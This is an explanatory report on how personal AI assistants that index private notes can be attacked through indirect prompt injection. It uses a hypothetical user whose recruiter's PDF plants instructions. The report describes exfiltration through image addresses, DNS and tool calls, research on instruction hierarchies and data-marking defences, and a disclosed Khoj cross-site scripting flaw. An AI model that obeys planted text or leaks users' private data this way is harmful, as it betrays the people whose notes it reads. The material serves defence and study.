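# Security risks of personal AI assistants that index a user's private notes and files

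## How an assistant reads private notes and where attackers can reach it

A personal AI assistant is a program that searches a user's notes, documents and past conversations and passes what it finds to a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever input it receives. Many assistants also search the web, and some can edit files, send messages or run commands. The security problem is that one input to the model may contain both a page of the user's diary and a paragraph written by a stranger, and the model may act on instructions in either. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need a password or any direct interaction with the assistant.

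Many people use such assistants with Obsidian, a note-taking program that keeps notes as plain text files on the user's disk. Obsidian opens a folder of notes, along with its settings and plugins, as a unit called a vault. A plugin is third-party code that runs inside the notes program or the assistant, and Obsidian gives its plugins the same access to the computer as it has.

Khoj is an open-source assistant that answers from the user's files and the public internet, and it can run on the company's cloud service or the user's own hardware, according to Khoj's *Overview*. Obsidian's *Khoj* page listed 55,000 downloads of the plugin in late November 2026, which excludes people who use Khoj only through a browser, a phone or the desktop program. Copilot for Obsidian, a plugin made by Brevilabs and unrelated to Microsoft's Copilot, is far more common, with 3.3 million downloads listed on Obsidian's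 *Copilot* page that same week. Download counts overstate the number of users, since one person may install a plugin on several machines. The fourth version of Copilot for Obsidian runs agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools) inside the vault.

OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project, runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat programs such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It had 372,800 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, on 19 May 2026, according to Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* page. In July 2026 the project claimed 4.5 million new "claws" a week, but this is its own count of instances, which nobody can convert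 into a number of users.

### Who writes in a vault

Ruth, an invented user, is thinking of changing jobs. Her vault holds a diary that covers her savings and a recent epilepsy diagnosis. It also holds a web page on negotiating job offers that she clipped months ago, a PDF job description from a recruiter she has never met, and a note on salary bands that a colleague shares with her and still edits. Ruth asks her assistant what to settle before answering the recruiter.

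Ruth wrote only the diary, though the whole vault feels like her own writing because she chose the folder and named the files. The web page's publisher decided what text the clipping tool copied, including any that a browser would not have displayed. The recruiter controls all the text in the PDF and can hide some of it by making it white on a white background. The colleague can change the shared note at any time, as can anyone who takes over the colleague's account. Other people's text can also enter the note if the colleague pastes it in without reading it closely. The vault therefore contains text of mixed provenance, which means where a passage came from and who could have written it. Obsidian's folder structure does not record provenance unless the user builds a record by hand.

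This kind of mixing is common in normal use. The sample setting in OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference* adds two outside folders, "team-docs" and "shared-notes", to the assistant's search. Anyone who can write to either folder can put text in front of the model.

### From files to passages

An assistant first builds an index, a searchable copy of the notes and files, so that it does not have to give the model the whole vault for each question. OpenClaw (2026) documents the procedure. The program cuts each file into passages of about 400 tokens (words or fragments of words), and neighbouring passages share 80 tokens. Each passage begins about 320 tokens after the last, so a 4,000-token document yields 13 passages. The overlap keeps a sentence at a cut from losing its context, but it also ensures, presumably unintentionally, that any run of up to 80 tokens falls whole into at least one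 passage. A short planted instruction therefore survives the cutting intact and reaches the model without most of the document that surrounded it.

The assistant then computes an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so that a program can find similar passages by comparing lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine, (*a*·*b*) / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which is the sum of their number-by-number products divided by the product of their vector lengths. A value near 1 means the passages are about much the same thing.

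Anyone who can edit an indexed file can change what the index contains, often without the user noticing. OpenClaw watches its memory files and starts to re-index them about a second and a half after a change. If an assistant treats a synchronised folder in the same way, an edit by Ruth's colleague becomes searchable before Ruth has opened the note. Indexing can also send private text to another company. A remote embedding service must receive a passage's text to turn it into numbers, so the diary may pass through that company's computers before Ruth has asked the assistant anything.

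### Retrieval

When Ruth types her question, the assistant searches the index for matching passages and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. OpenClaw's *Builtin memory engine* can search by embedding, which finds passages with a similar meaning, by keyword, which finds exact terms such as names and error messages, or by both. The hybrid search runs the two side by side and merges their scores by weight. The sample configuration gives the embedding score a weight of 0.7 and the keyword score 0.3.

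Suppose a diary entry scores 0.80 for meaning and 0.20 for keywords. Its total is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62. The recruiter's PDF, which repeats the words "offer" and "recruiter", might score 0.70 and 0.90, for a total of 0.76, and so rank above the diary entry. The same configuration has a setting that favours recent text with a half-life of 30 days. Where it applies, an entry from two months ago keeps a quarter of its score. Neither calculation accounts for who wrote the passage. The recruiter also did not need to know how the index works, since a document about the job is bound to match a question about it.

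According to OpenClaw's documentation, a search returns a snippet of up to about 700 characters, the file path, the line numbers, the score and the name of the embedding model. The list doesn't include the text's author, though the path may hint at one if Ruth keeps strangers' files in a separate folder. A 700-character snippet can easily hold an instruction but has little room for the context that would make it look odd.

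How a file reaches an assistant depends on its type. OpenClaw's memory search covers only Markdown, the plain-text format that Obsidian uses, so Ruth's PDF would reach it as an attachment or after conversion. Khoj reads PDF, Word and Notion files directly, and Copilot's local search tool connects the vault with PDFs and e-books.

### Web search in both directions

An assistant asked about a job offer may search the web. One sample request for Copilot for Obsidian's agent is "Research web and my vault and draft a note", followed by a topic. The agent decides which searches to run and handles results from the web and the vault in the same task.

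Each page the assistant opens brings in text from its publisher and from anyone who could comment on it or edit it. Ruth has at least seen the page she clipped, but she will probably never look at the six pages the assistant skims for her.

Private information can leave the computer through web searches even without an attacker. To search well, the model builds a query from what it has just read, including the diary. A sensible query for Ruth would combine epilepsy, job offers and the town where she lives. The search provider then learns of a diagnosis that Ruth has told nobody at work, and can link it to a network address or an account. If an intermediary service runs the search, it receives the same information. The hosted features of Copilot, for example, receive search queries, web addresses and files, along with a random identifier for the installation. The company states that it processes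 such content transiently, does not retain it and does not train models on it, but these commitments cover only what happens after the content has left Ruth's computer.

The search provider sees an assistant's search queries, while a site's owner sees the exact address of each page the assistant requests from the site. An attacker who runs a site can therefore read anything that a manipulated model writes into an address on that site.

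### One input

The assistant now assembles the text for the model, starting with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and adding Ruth's question, the retrieved passages, the web results and whatever it has kept from earlier sessions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the danger arises here because all the parts are "glued together into a sequence of tokens", and models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's input as a command. Databases have a formal way to keep commands and data apart, but language models do not yet have an equally firm one.

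Developers try to mark where outside content begins and ends. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page, the program puts boundary markers and a source label around this content and removes character strings that could pass for the start of a new speaker's turn. The label is useful, but it is more text in the same sequence, and the model must have learned to respect it. The label also depends on how the text arrived. A page the assistant has just fetched is plainly external, but once Ruth has clipped that page into her vault, a search of her notes can return the same words with only a file path attached.

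At this point, a single document contains a trust boundary, a place where data or control passes between parties who do not deserve equal trust. The danger is cross-source contamination, in which text from one source changes what the assistant does with another. A sentence in the recruiter's PDF might lead the model to omit the colleague's salary figures from its answer or to quote the diary unnecessarily.

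If the model is remote, its provider also receives everything in the input. Some free models in Copilot's list carry a warning because their provider may log or train on prompts.

### Answers, tools and memory

The model can write an answer or call a tool by writing a structured request that the surrounding program carries out. Some tools come with the assistant, and others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer files or actions to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 describes an assistant that watches a parent's inbox for school emails and forwards the important ones to Telegram, and another that looks up a receipt in the email archive and messages the answer to the user's brother. Both send information from private email without a person checking the message first.

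The model writes each tool call, and its choice of tool, recipient and content depends on all the text in its input. An attacker who can add text to that input can therefore turn a tool call into an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which private data can leave. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) reviews two weeks of daily reports by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on flaws in AI tools, most of them for programmers, and finds that the same few routes recur. One is any tool that makes a web request. Another is the DNS lookup that turns a site's name into a network address, because an attacker who runs the name server for a domain can receive stolen text as part of the name being looked up. Lists of permitted sites protect less than they seem to when they include a whole cloud provider, since anyone can rent space there.

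Even an assistant without tools has a client, the program that shows its answers, which may be a web page, a desktop program or a panel in the notes program. Clients usually display Markdown, which can include images by address. If the model writes an image address that contains a line from the diary, the client sends that line to the server when it requests the image. Ruth does not have to click on anything and may see only a broken image. A link can leak the line in a similar way, but only if she clicks it. Khoj has had a disclosed flaw of this general kind, in which planted text led to a leak.

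Finally, parts of the exchange may be saved. Many assistants keep a memory file, which they write for themselves and reread in later sessions. OpenClaw indexes its own memory files along with anything else the user adds. Users can also save answers themselves. Khoj's *Extend your Second Brain in Obsidian with AI* lists as a feature that users can insert an answer at the cursor to "store, edit, and index it". If the recruiter's text has distorted an answer and Ruth saves it, the distorted answer is now in a note in her own folder, where later searches can find it even if she deletes the PDF.

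Padmanabhan (2026) notes in *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* that OpenClaw keeps credentials and session transcripts in one directory on disk, so someone who copies that directory gets access tokens and conversations for many services at once.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison summarizes these risks in a test that users can apply without knowing a product's details. Data theft by prompt injection becomes possible when one system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Ruth's assistant meets the first condition through the diary, and arguably through the salary note. It meets the second through the PDF, the clipped page and every search result. A single image in the answer panel is enough to meet the third.

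To attack Ruth, the recruiter, or someone posing as one, could put an instruction in the PDF in a form that a human reader would miss. When Ruth asks her question, the assistant retrieves that passage along with diary entries about the job. The model follows the instruction and writes an image address that contains her diagnosis, and the client loads it. Each component works as designed, so no single one is the obvious thing to fix.

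Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft. If Ruth keeps the diary out of the index, there is little to steal. If she lets the assistant read only what she wrote, nobody else can plant the instruction, but the assistant loses most of its use to her. Vendors have mostly worked on the third condition, a way to send data out. Willison reported in June 2025 that they had promptly fixed almost all of the known cases, usually by blocking it. He added that this protection lapses once users combine tools themselves, because no vendor then sees the whole system. In January 2026, Padmanabhan checked OpenClaw for the three conditions and found them all.

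The test covers data theft but not misdirection. Even if the assistant had no way to send data out, the PDF could still persuade the model to tell Ruth that the offer expires tonight. An attack may also fail when all three conditions are met. Willison wrote that there was a "very good chance" a model would obey, and models have improved since. OpenClaw's documentation now describes the leading models as substantially more resistant but still advises hard limits on tools. It also warns that an assistant is exposed even if only its owner can message it, because the search results, emails and attachments it reads can carry instructions.

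### What "local" means

Makers of these products often respond to privacy concerns by calling them "local". Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger described OpenClaw as "local-first", and the makers of Copilot and Khoj make related claims. The word can refer to the files, the index, the model or the server, and a product may keep one of these local and the others remote.

Local files are stored on the user's disk, so no notes company can read, lose or hand them over, and they remain if the company closes. Once an assistant has access, the location of the original matters less. With Copilot, the notes stay in the vault, but prompts "and any included context" go to whichever model the user has chosen. Ruth's PDF is also a local file, but that does not make it safer.

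A local index keeps the searchable copy on the user's machine, so there is no central store of many people's notes for an intruder to find. But the assistant may still send the notes to a remote service for indexing. OpenClaw keeps its index in a database file on the user's disk, but according to its documentation, it uses OpenAI's embedding service by default. A user who wants local embeddings has to install a separate plugin and point it at a model file. Some versions can also fall back from a local to a remote service unless the user turns this off. Even with a local index, retrieved passages leave the machine when a remote model has to read them.

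A local model closes that gap because the question, diary and answer all stay on the computer, which keeps Ruth's diagnosis from the model provider. Web queries, image requests and messages still go out. A local model also reads the same planted text as a remote one would, and it may be easier to hijack. OpenClaw's documentation warns that smaller models are more vulnerable, and most models that fit on a home computer are small. The documentation also says that some self-hosted software can mistake certain strings inside a document for the markers that start a new turn in the conversation.

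A local server is a program on the user's machine that other programs talk to over a network address. Khoj's Obsidian plugin uses one when the user hosts Khoj personally. Khoj's *Obsidian* page gives the default address as 127.0.0.1, which always means "this computer". Other machines cannot connect to a server that listens only at that address, but programs on the same computer can, and a page open in the user's browser may be able to try. The server may still send its own requests to other machines, since Khoj works with online models as well as local ones.

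Users sometimes open such a server to their home or office network to reach it from a phone. Padmanabhan points out that outsiders could then trigger actions remotely if authentication is weak and powerful tools are enabled. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes that each gateway, the process through which its messages and tools run, has one trust boundary, which covers either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. It recommends separate gateways and credentials for people who don't trust each other, ideally on separate machines or user accounts. Ruth is the only operator of her gateway, so she meets the guidance's assumption even though the recruiter's PDF is still in her index.

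## Theory of why models confuse instructions with data

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model retrieves, rather than typing them to the model as early work had assumed. The researchers demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line" between data and instructions. Ordinary software can store or display a document without running it, but they considered a language model's processing of a retrieved document analogous to running whatever code a stranger has put in it. The attacker may need only to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. The paper also warns that a model working offline on personal files, such as private notes,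 is open to the same attack if someone can tamper with the files.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Databases had a similar problem, and programmers largely solved it. Suppose a website lets visitors search a collection of notes by title, and builds each query by pasting the visitor's text into a line of SQL, the language of database queries. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a title can make the database reveal or delete other people's notes. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. They write the query in advance with an empty slot for the title, which fixes what the database will search and what it will return. The visitor's text can then only fill the slot. If someone types a valid command to delete every note, the database searches for a note with that title instead of running the command.

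Language models have no counterpart to this remedy, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). A database engine carries out SQL instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, including any label that marks a passage as data.

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that they can fix a language model in the same way, so he advises them to make attacks less likely and less damaging. He considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop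 SQL injection.

The mixing begins at the model's first step, which turns each token into a list of numbers called a token embedding. A standard model gives the word "send" the same list in the developer's instructions as in the recruiter's PDF. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 users' messages and found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on how the model splits text. This overlap is unsurprising, since people give orders and describe things in much the same words. It doesn't prove that models can't separate instructions from data, because later layers combine each token with its surroundings and could in principle distinguish its role from them.

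### Labels and style

Model makers help the network tell instructions from data by wrapping each part of the input in role tags, which mark it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags affect the network's internal activity. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags in turn and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only from differences the tag caused.

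They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in the user's tags, the passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. A reasoning style therefore had the same effect on the model's internal state as a reasoning tag, and when the two conflicted, the style determined the result.

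Ye and colleagues found the same pattern for other roles and models. If it holds in a notes assistant, the model may give some of Ruth's authority to a paragraph in the recruiter's PDF that reads like one of her own requests, however the program has labelled it. A classifier's score is only indirect evidence of how a model treats a passage, but attempts to make agents leak data succeeded far more often where the scores indicated the most confusion.

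### Measuring separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how well a model keeps instructions and data apart, which anyone can compute from the model's answers. The test places a short request, called a probe, once in the instruction and once in the data, and compares the model's responses. In one of the 9,160 test cases, the task is to classify the mood of a text about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the collective noun for crows. The answer, "murder", is unlikely to appear in an analysis of the text's mood, so its presence shows that the model obeyed the probe.

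The separation score is the share of probes obeyed in the instruction that the model ignores in the data:

separation = (probes obeyed in the instruction and ignored in the data) / (probes obeyed in the instruction)

Suppose a model receives 1,000 probes and obeys 900 of them when they appear as instructions. When those 900 appear in the data, it ignores 360 and obeys 540, so its score is 360/900 = 0.40. The score excludes the 100 probes that the model does not obey even as instructions.

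A companion measure, the utility score, includes those 100 probes. It is the share of all probes that the model obeys as instructions, here 900/1,000 = 0.90. A model could score well on separation by obeying very few instructions, which a low utility score would reveal. Google's small Gemma-2B came close to this with a prompt designed to improve separation. It scored 92.4% on separation but 15.3% on utility, so out of 1,000 probes it would obey about 153 as instructions and ignore about 141 of those as data.

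Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, all now outdated. In the simplest setup, their separation scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%. Larger models tended to score lower than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they were better at carrying out two tasks at once. GPT-4's score rose from 20.8% to 95.3% when a prompt explained which part was data, but GPT-4 had also helped generate the test cases, which may have given it an advantage. Further training raised the average separation score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5% but cut their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

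The score differs from an attack success rate because the probes are harmless, each test lasts a single turn, and nobody rewrites failed probes. It is also based on the assumption that a model should never act on a request in the data, which suits a program that sorts product reviews better than one that works with a person's notes.

### Notes that the user wants followed

Notes that the assistant retrieves as data can also be instructions, depending on what the user wants done with them. Ruth's vault contains a letter template that calls for the date at the top and no more than three paragraphs. When she asks the assistant to answer the recruiter using her template, it has to follow the template. The same applies when she asks it to scale a recipe to six people or work through a to-do list.

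Suppose a line in the salary note reads "Send Dana the current bands before Friday", and Ruth asks her assistant to clear any outstanding tasks in her notes. If Ruth wrote the line, the assistant should probably send the bands. If her colleague wrote it as a reminder to himself, the assistant should not send them. If someone who has taken over the colleague's account added it, sending the bands would leak them. The right behaviour depends on who wrote the line and what Ruth meant by her request, and the assistant can't tell either from the line alone.

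Detecting hostile text by its effect on the model is difficult because useful text also affects the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that retrieval has little value unless the retrieved material influences the answer. Filtering by wording has a similar problem. The defence in *VIGIL* (2026) cleans up tool descriptions by deleting commands, words such as "must" and "should", and lists of steps. This is reasonable for a tool description, which only needs to state what the tool does, but the same filter would delete the method from a recipe.

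Other designs judge an instruction by the user's task and the instruction's source. Under the rules of *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that checks agents for prompt injection, instructions in outside text count as harmless if the user's task needs them. Another rule treats content as benign if it comes from a source the user named, so instructions in Alice's email are allowed when the task is to read Alice's email. These rules would allow Ruth's template. Taken literally, they would also allow the recruiter's hidden instruction whenever Ruth asks the assistant to read his PDF. A trust-ranking prompt in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) is stricter. It tells the model to consider where tool outputs come from and forbids any action requested only in a tool's output. This blocks the recruiter's instruction, but it could also block a task that Ruth wrote on her list and did not repeat in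 her question.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this ambiguity with pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection filters, which receive only the email, distinguished the versions about as well as chance (they scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). The test was hard because the emails contained none of the stock phrases that such filters are trained to catch. But no filter that receives only the email could check the claim of authority, because the email doesn't contain a record of what the user has permitted.

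One proposal is to judge an action by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether information may be shared depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the conditions for sharing it. In the salary note, the receiver is Dana and the information is pay, but the assistant cannot tell who made the request or whether Ruth agreed to it.

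Some harmful text contains no request. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers false claims about a competitor's software that lead an agent to install the wrong program. Defences that look for instructions to remove miss such claims. Similarly, if the recruiter's PDF understates what similar jobs pay, Ruth's assistant may advise her to accept too low a salary, even if its model has a perfect separation score.

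### Ranked sources

One way to address this confusion is to train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems solved that problem with privilege levels, and the paper proposed levels for instructions, so that a model defers to the more privileged source when two conflict. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels, and it learned to follow lower-level requests that were compatible with higher-level ones and to ignore those that were not.

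Later work has refined the ranking and the training. *IH-Challenge* (2026) ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. It starts with the highest role's constraints and narrows the set of acceptable responses as it moves down the list. A short program can check the answers to its training tasks, so the trainers can search for hard conflicts without relying on another model to judge the responses. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises a model more for violating the top ones. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates examples from pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions, using a program to produce both the response to prefer and the one to avoid.

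Ranking sources of instructions helps most when they plainly conflict. If Ruth asks for a summary and the PDF contains an instruction to send an email, the user outranks the tool and the model should summarise. But if she asks the assistant to work through her notes, the planted line about Dana doesn't contradict her request, so the ranking gives no reason to refuse it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a set of 2,688 test scenarios, reflects the field's emphasis on conflict. 1,824 of its scenarios set the user against text from a tool, and only 66 involve a user and a tool without a conflict. It can therefore measure disobedience much better than excessive caution with useful notes.

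A vault would also need several trust levels for its search results, because Ruth's diary, her colleague's note and the recruiter's PDF do not deserve equal trust. In April 2026, *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reported that thirteen models handled many levels badly. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% of cases right. GPT-5.4 got 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels. By the paper's estimate, about 80% was attainable, so flawed questions explain only part of the shortfall.

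Any ranking also depends on the program that assigns the labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that a model trained to respect privileged labels will give more influence to any text that carries one. If an assistant puts retrieved notes under the user's label because they come from the user's vault, this training makes the model more likely to follow instructions the recruiter wrote in them.

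### Marking data inside the network

An attacker can sometimes imitate the role tags that mark text as instructions or data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the mark in each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, which someone writing a document cannot edit. The surrounding program labels each token as instruction or data. The model uses an instruction token's embedding unchanged. It splits a data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*).

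The rotation doesn't change the length of each list or the angles between data tokens, so it preserves the relations between words. It also puts every data token at a right angle to the same word used as an instruction: 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The method adds no trainable numbers to the network. Developers can apply it to an existing model, then train the model on ordinary examples so that it learns what the rotation means.

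Compared with standard models that had special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data, ASIDE raised the separation score by between 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 (Mistral 7B), mostly with little change in usefulness. An earlier method called ISE, which adds a learned offset to the data tokens instead of rotating them, brought no consistent gain. A classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer of both ASIDE and ISE models, but in the ISE models its accuracy fell in later layers to about the level seen in a standard model.

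To test whether the rotation caused the improvement, Zverev and colleagues left the embeddings of the probes in the data unrotated in a trained ASIDE model. The model then followed the probes almost twice as often. But the ASIDE models still followed some planted instructions in every attack test, and for several models the gain on some tests was small or absent.

The experiments used small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and single exchanges in which the system's design fixes each token's role. An email program can treat every email as data, but a notes assistant that treated every note as data would give Ruth's template and the recruiter's PDF the same rotation. The paper suggests that further rotations could represent more levels, but the assistant would still need a record of each passage's level.

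### Whether the problem has a solution

People who call prompt injection unsolvable may mean that no guarantee of safety exists, that no current model is safe, or that no model could ever be safe. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

Pant and colleagues prove a result about guarantees for models that process trusted and untrusted text in one shared network, with no built-in barrier between them, and let that network decide on actions such as tool calls. They define semantic-faithful control, which requires a model to make the same decision about such actions when two untrusted texts mean the same thing but differ in form, such as spelling or encoding.

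The proof first considers how accurately any detector could identify a passage's source from the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *T*), where *T* measures how far the two sets of representations differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At *T* = 0.98, the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time. Next, untrusted text must influence the part of the network that makes decisions, since otherwise the model could not use the document. Finally, training covers a finite number of examples, but an attacker can reword a text in endlessly many ways, so good behaviour on the training examples can't guarantee good behaviour on all the others.

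That last step supports the claim that training alone gives no guarantee. The paper also concludes that the property must fail somewhere, which does not follow. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would satisfy the property because it would make the same decision for every wording. The property is also an odd measure of safety, because a model that obeyed the recruiter's instruction in every wording would satisfy it too. In the paper's small test, two models refused all five attacks, although the planted text changed the length and tone of some answers.

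The proof also does not cover networks with separate channels for trusted and untrusted text, or systems in which a program outside the model approves each action. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. But an ASIDE model still has to learn how to treat rotated tokens, and its remaining failures show that a model can follow instructions in text marked as data even when nobody can forge the mark.

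The claim that no current model is safe is empirical. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that failed attempts to separate instructions from data can never prove separation impossible. One model that reliably separated them would refute the claim, but a model that has passed every test so far may still fail against a better attack.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the strongest case that no model could succeed, because their argument doesn't depend on how the model works. They imagine two situations that look identical to an agent after it has checked everything it can. The department head has approved a travel refund in one, and an attacker has invented the approval in the other. Because the agent can't distinguish them, it must pay the refund with the same probability *p* in both. It wrongly withholds the genuine refund with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly pays the false one with probability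 *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1, as they would for a human assistant with the same information. For example, an agent that pays 80% of the time withholds 20% of genuine refunds and pays 80% of false ones.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the argument doesn't establish that such a pair of situations always exists. An assistant may be able to tell the two apart by using a signed message, checking an outside record or asking the user. In Ruth's case, a trustworthy record of who wrote the line about Dana would settle part of the question, and asking her would settle most of the rest. "No model could" is therefore true of a model that must act alone on claims it cannot check, but nobody has shown that it is true of assistants in general.

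None of these arguments gives a failure rate. A model lacks a guarantee whether it obeys one planted instruction in ten million or one in three, but the difference matters enormously to a user, as does the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, however, and an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer. Theory also cannot predict how many notes in Ruth's vault an assistant would be unable to judge, because that depends on how she keeps them and what the assistant can check.

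## Disclosed cases of planted text leaking private data

Security researchers test whether planted text can steal data from a real product by building a working attack, which they then report to the developers. One such report, about Khoj, became CVE-2024-25639 in the public register of known software flaws run by the non-profit MITRE. According to MITRE's entry, *Prompt Injection triggered XSS vulnerability in Khoj Obsidian, Desktop and Web clients* (2024), the planted text can come from a document the user has indexed or from a web page that Khoj reads when the user types the command /online.

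### An answer that runs as code

Suppose Ruth uses a version of Khoj older than 1.13.0, which fixed the flaw. The recruiter's PDF contains a short piece of HTML, the code of web pages, along with a pretext for the model to repeat it. When Ruth asks about the job, Khoj retrieves the passage and the model copies the code into its answer. The code has not run yet, and a plain text window would display it harmlessly as text.

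Khoj's clients, however, display answers as part of a web page. The old versions did not adequately remove code from answers before displaying them, so a client could run the recruiter's script as part of the page. This is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs inside a page that the user trusts, and it was a well-known website flaw long before language models. An attacker usually gets the code onto the page through a form or a specially made link, but in Khoj's case the code arrived in the model's answer.

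A script can read the rest of the page, including Ruth's earlier questions and the answers, and send its own requests, whereas the broken image described earlier leaks only what the model wrote into its address. In the web client, a script could presumably also act through her logged-in session. The Obsidian client may have been the most dangerous place for a script to run, because Obsidian gives its plugins broad access to the computer. The CVE record covers all three clients (web, desktop and Obsidian) but has no details on what a script could do in each.

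Version 1.13.0 added two defences against code in an answer running in the user's browser. Its release notes, which appear in Safety's *PyPi* (2024), an entry in a commercial database of flaws in Python packages, credit a user called calligraf0 with finding the problem. The first defence is sanitisation, which removes or disables anything in the answer that a browser would run. The second is a content security policy, a set of rules that a page gives the browser about where it may load scripts, images and other material from, and whether it may run scripts written into the page itself. If sanitisation misses some code, a strict policy can still stop it from running.

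Both barriers work because browsers and databases can keep code separate from text. Khoj's developers could rely on this once they treated the model's answer as untrusted text.

Neither barrier stops the model from receiving the recruiter's passage alongside the diary, or from repeating or obeying it. A patched client removes the HTML or shows it as odd characters. But if the PDF contains an instruction to leave out the colleague's salary figures, the resulting answer has no code for the client to remove. The release notes also describe the change only as a defence against scripts and do not mention images, which can carry data out without any script.

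A content security policy also protects only the pages that have one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1492* describes another scripting flaw in Khoj, where the scheduled tasks page displayed text from a web request without sanitizing it. Version 1.15.0 fixed this and added such a policy to all the web client's configuration pages. Khoj later fixed an access-control flaw, listed as CVE-2025-69207 in CVELogic's *khoj CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List*, in the step that connects it to a user's Notion account.

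### Two ratings for one flaw

According to the change history in *CVE-2024-25639* (2024), GitHub, which published the Khoj record, rated the vulnerability's severity at 5.9 out of 10 (medium) on 8 July 2024. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it at 7.5 (high) on 22 August.

Both raters used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which adds two scores, one for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and one for how much damage follows. CIRCL's *fkie_cve-2024-25639* (2024) lists both ratings, each with an exploitability score of 1.6. Both raters judged that an attacker could work over a network without an account, but that the attack was complex and required the user to do something.

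The whole gap comes from the damage score. Its three parts are confidentiality (whether the attacker can read data), integrity (whether the attacker can change it) and availability (whether the attacker can stop the system from working). Each counts as 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. For a flaw like this one, whose effects stay within the vulnerable program, the formula is:

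impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

GitHub rated the loss of confidentiality as high, of integrity as none and of availability as low. That gives 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 1 × 0.78] = 4.22. Adding 1.62 for exploitability makes 5.84, which rounds up to 5.9. The NVD rated all three losses as high, which gives 6.42 × [1 − 0.44³] = 5.87. Adding the same 1.62 makes 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5.

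GitHub's rating for integrity looks too low because it gives no weight to the possibility that a script running in the answer panel could change the answer Ruth reads. The NVD's rating for availability looks too high, since nothing in the record suggests that a script in one user's client could shut Khoj down. High integrity loss and low availability loss would produce a score of 7.1, so the NVD's total is probably more accurate.

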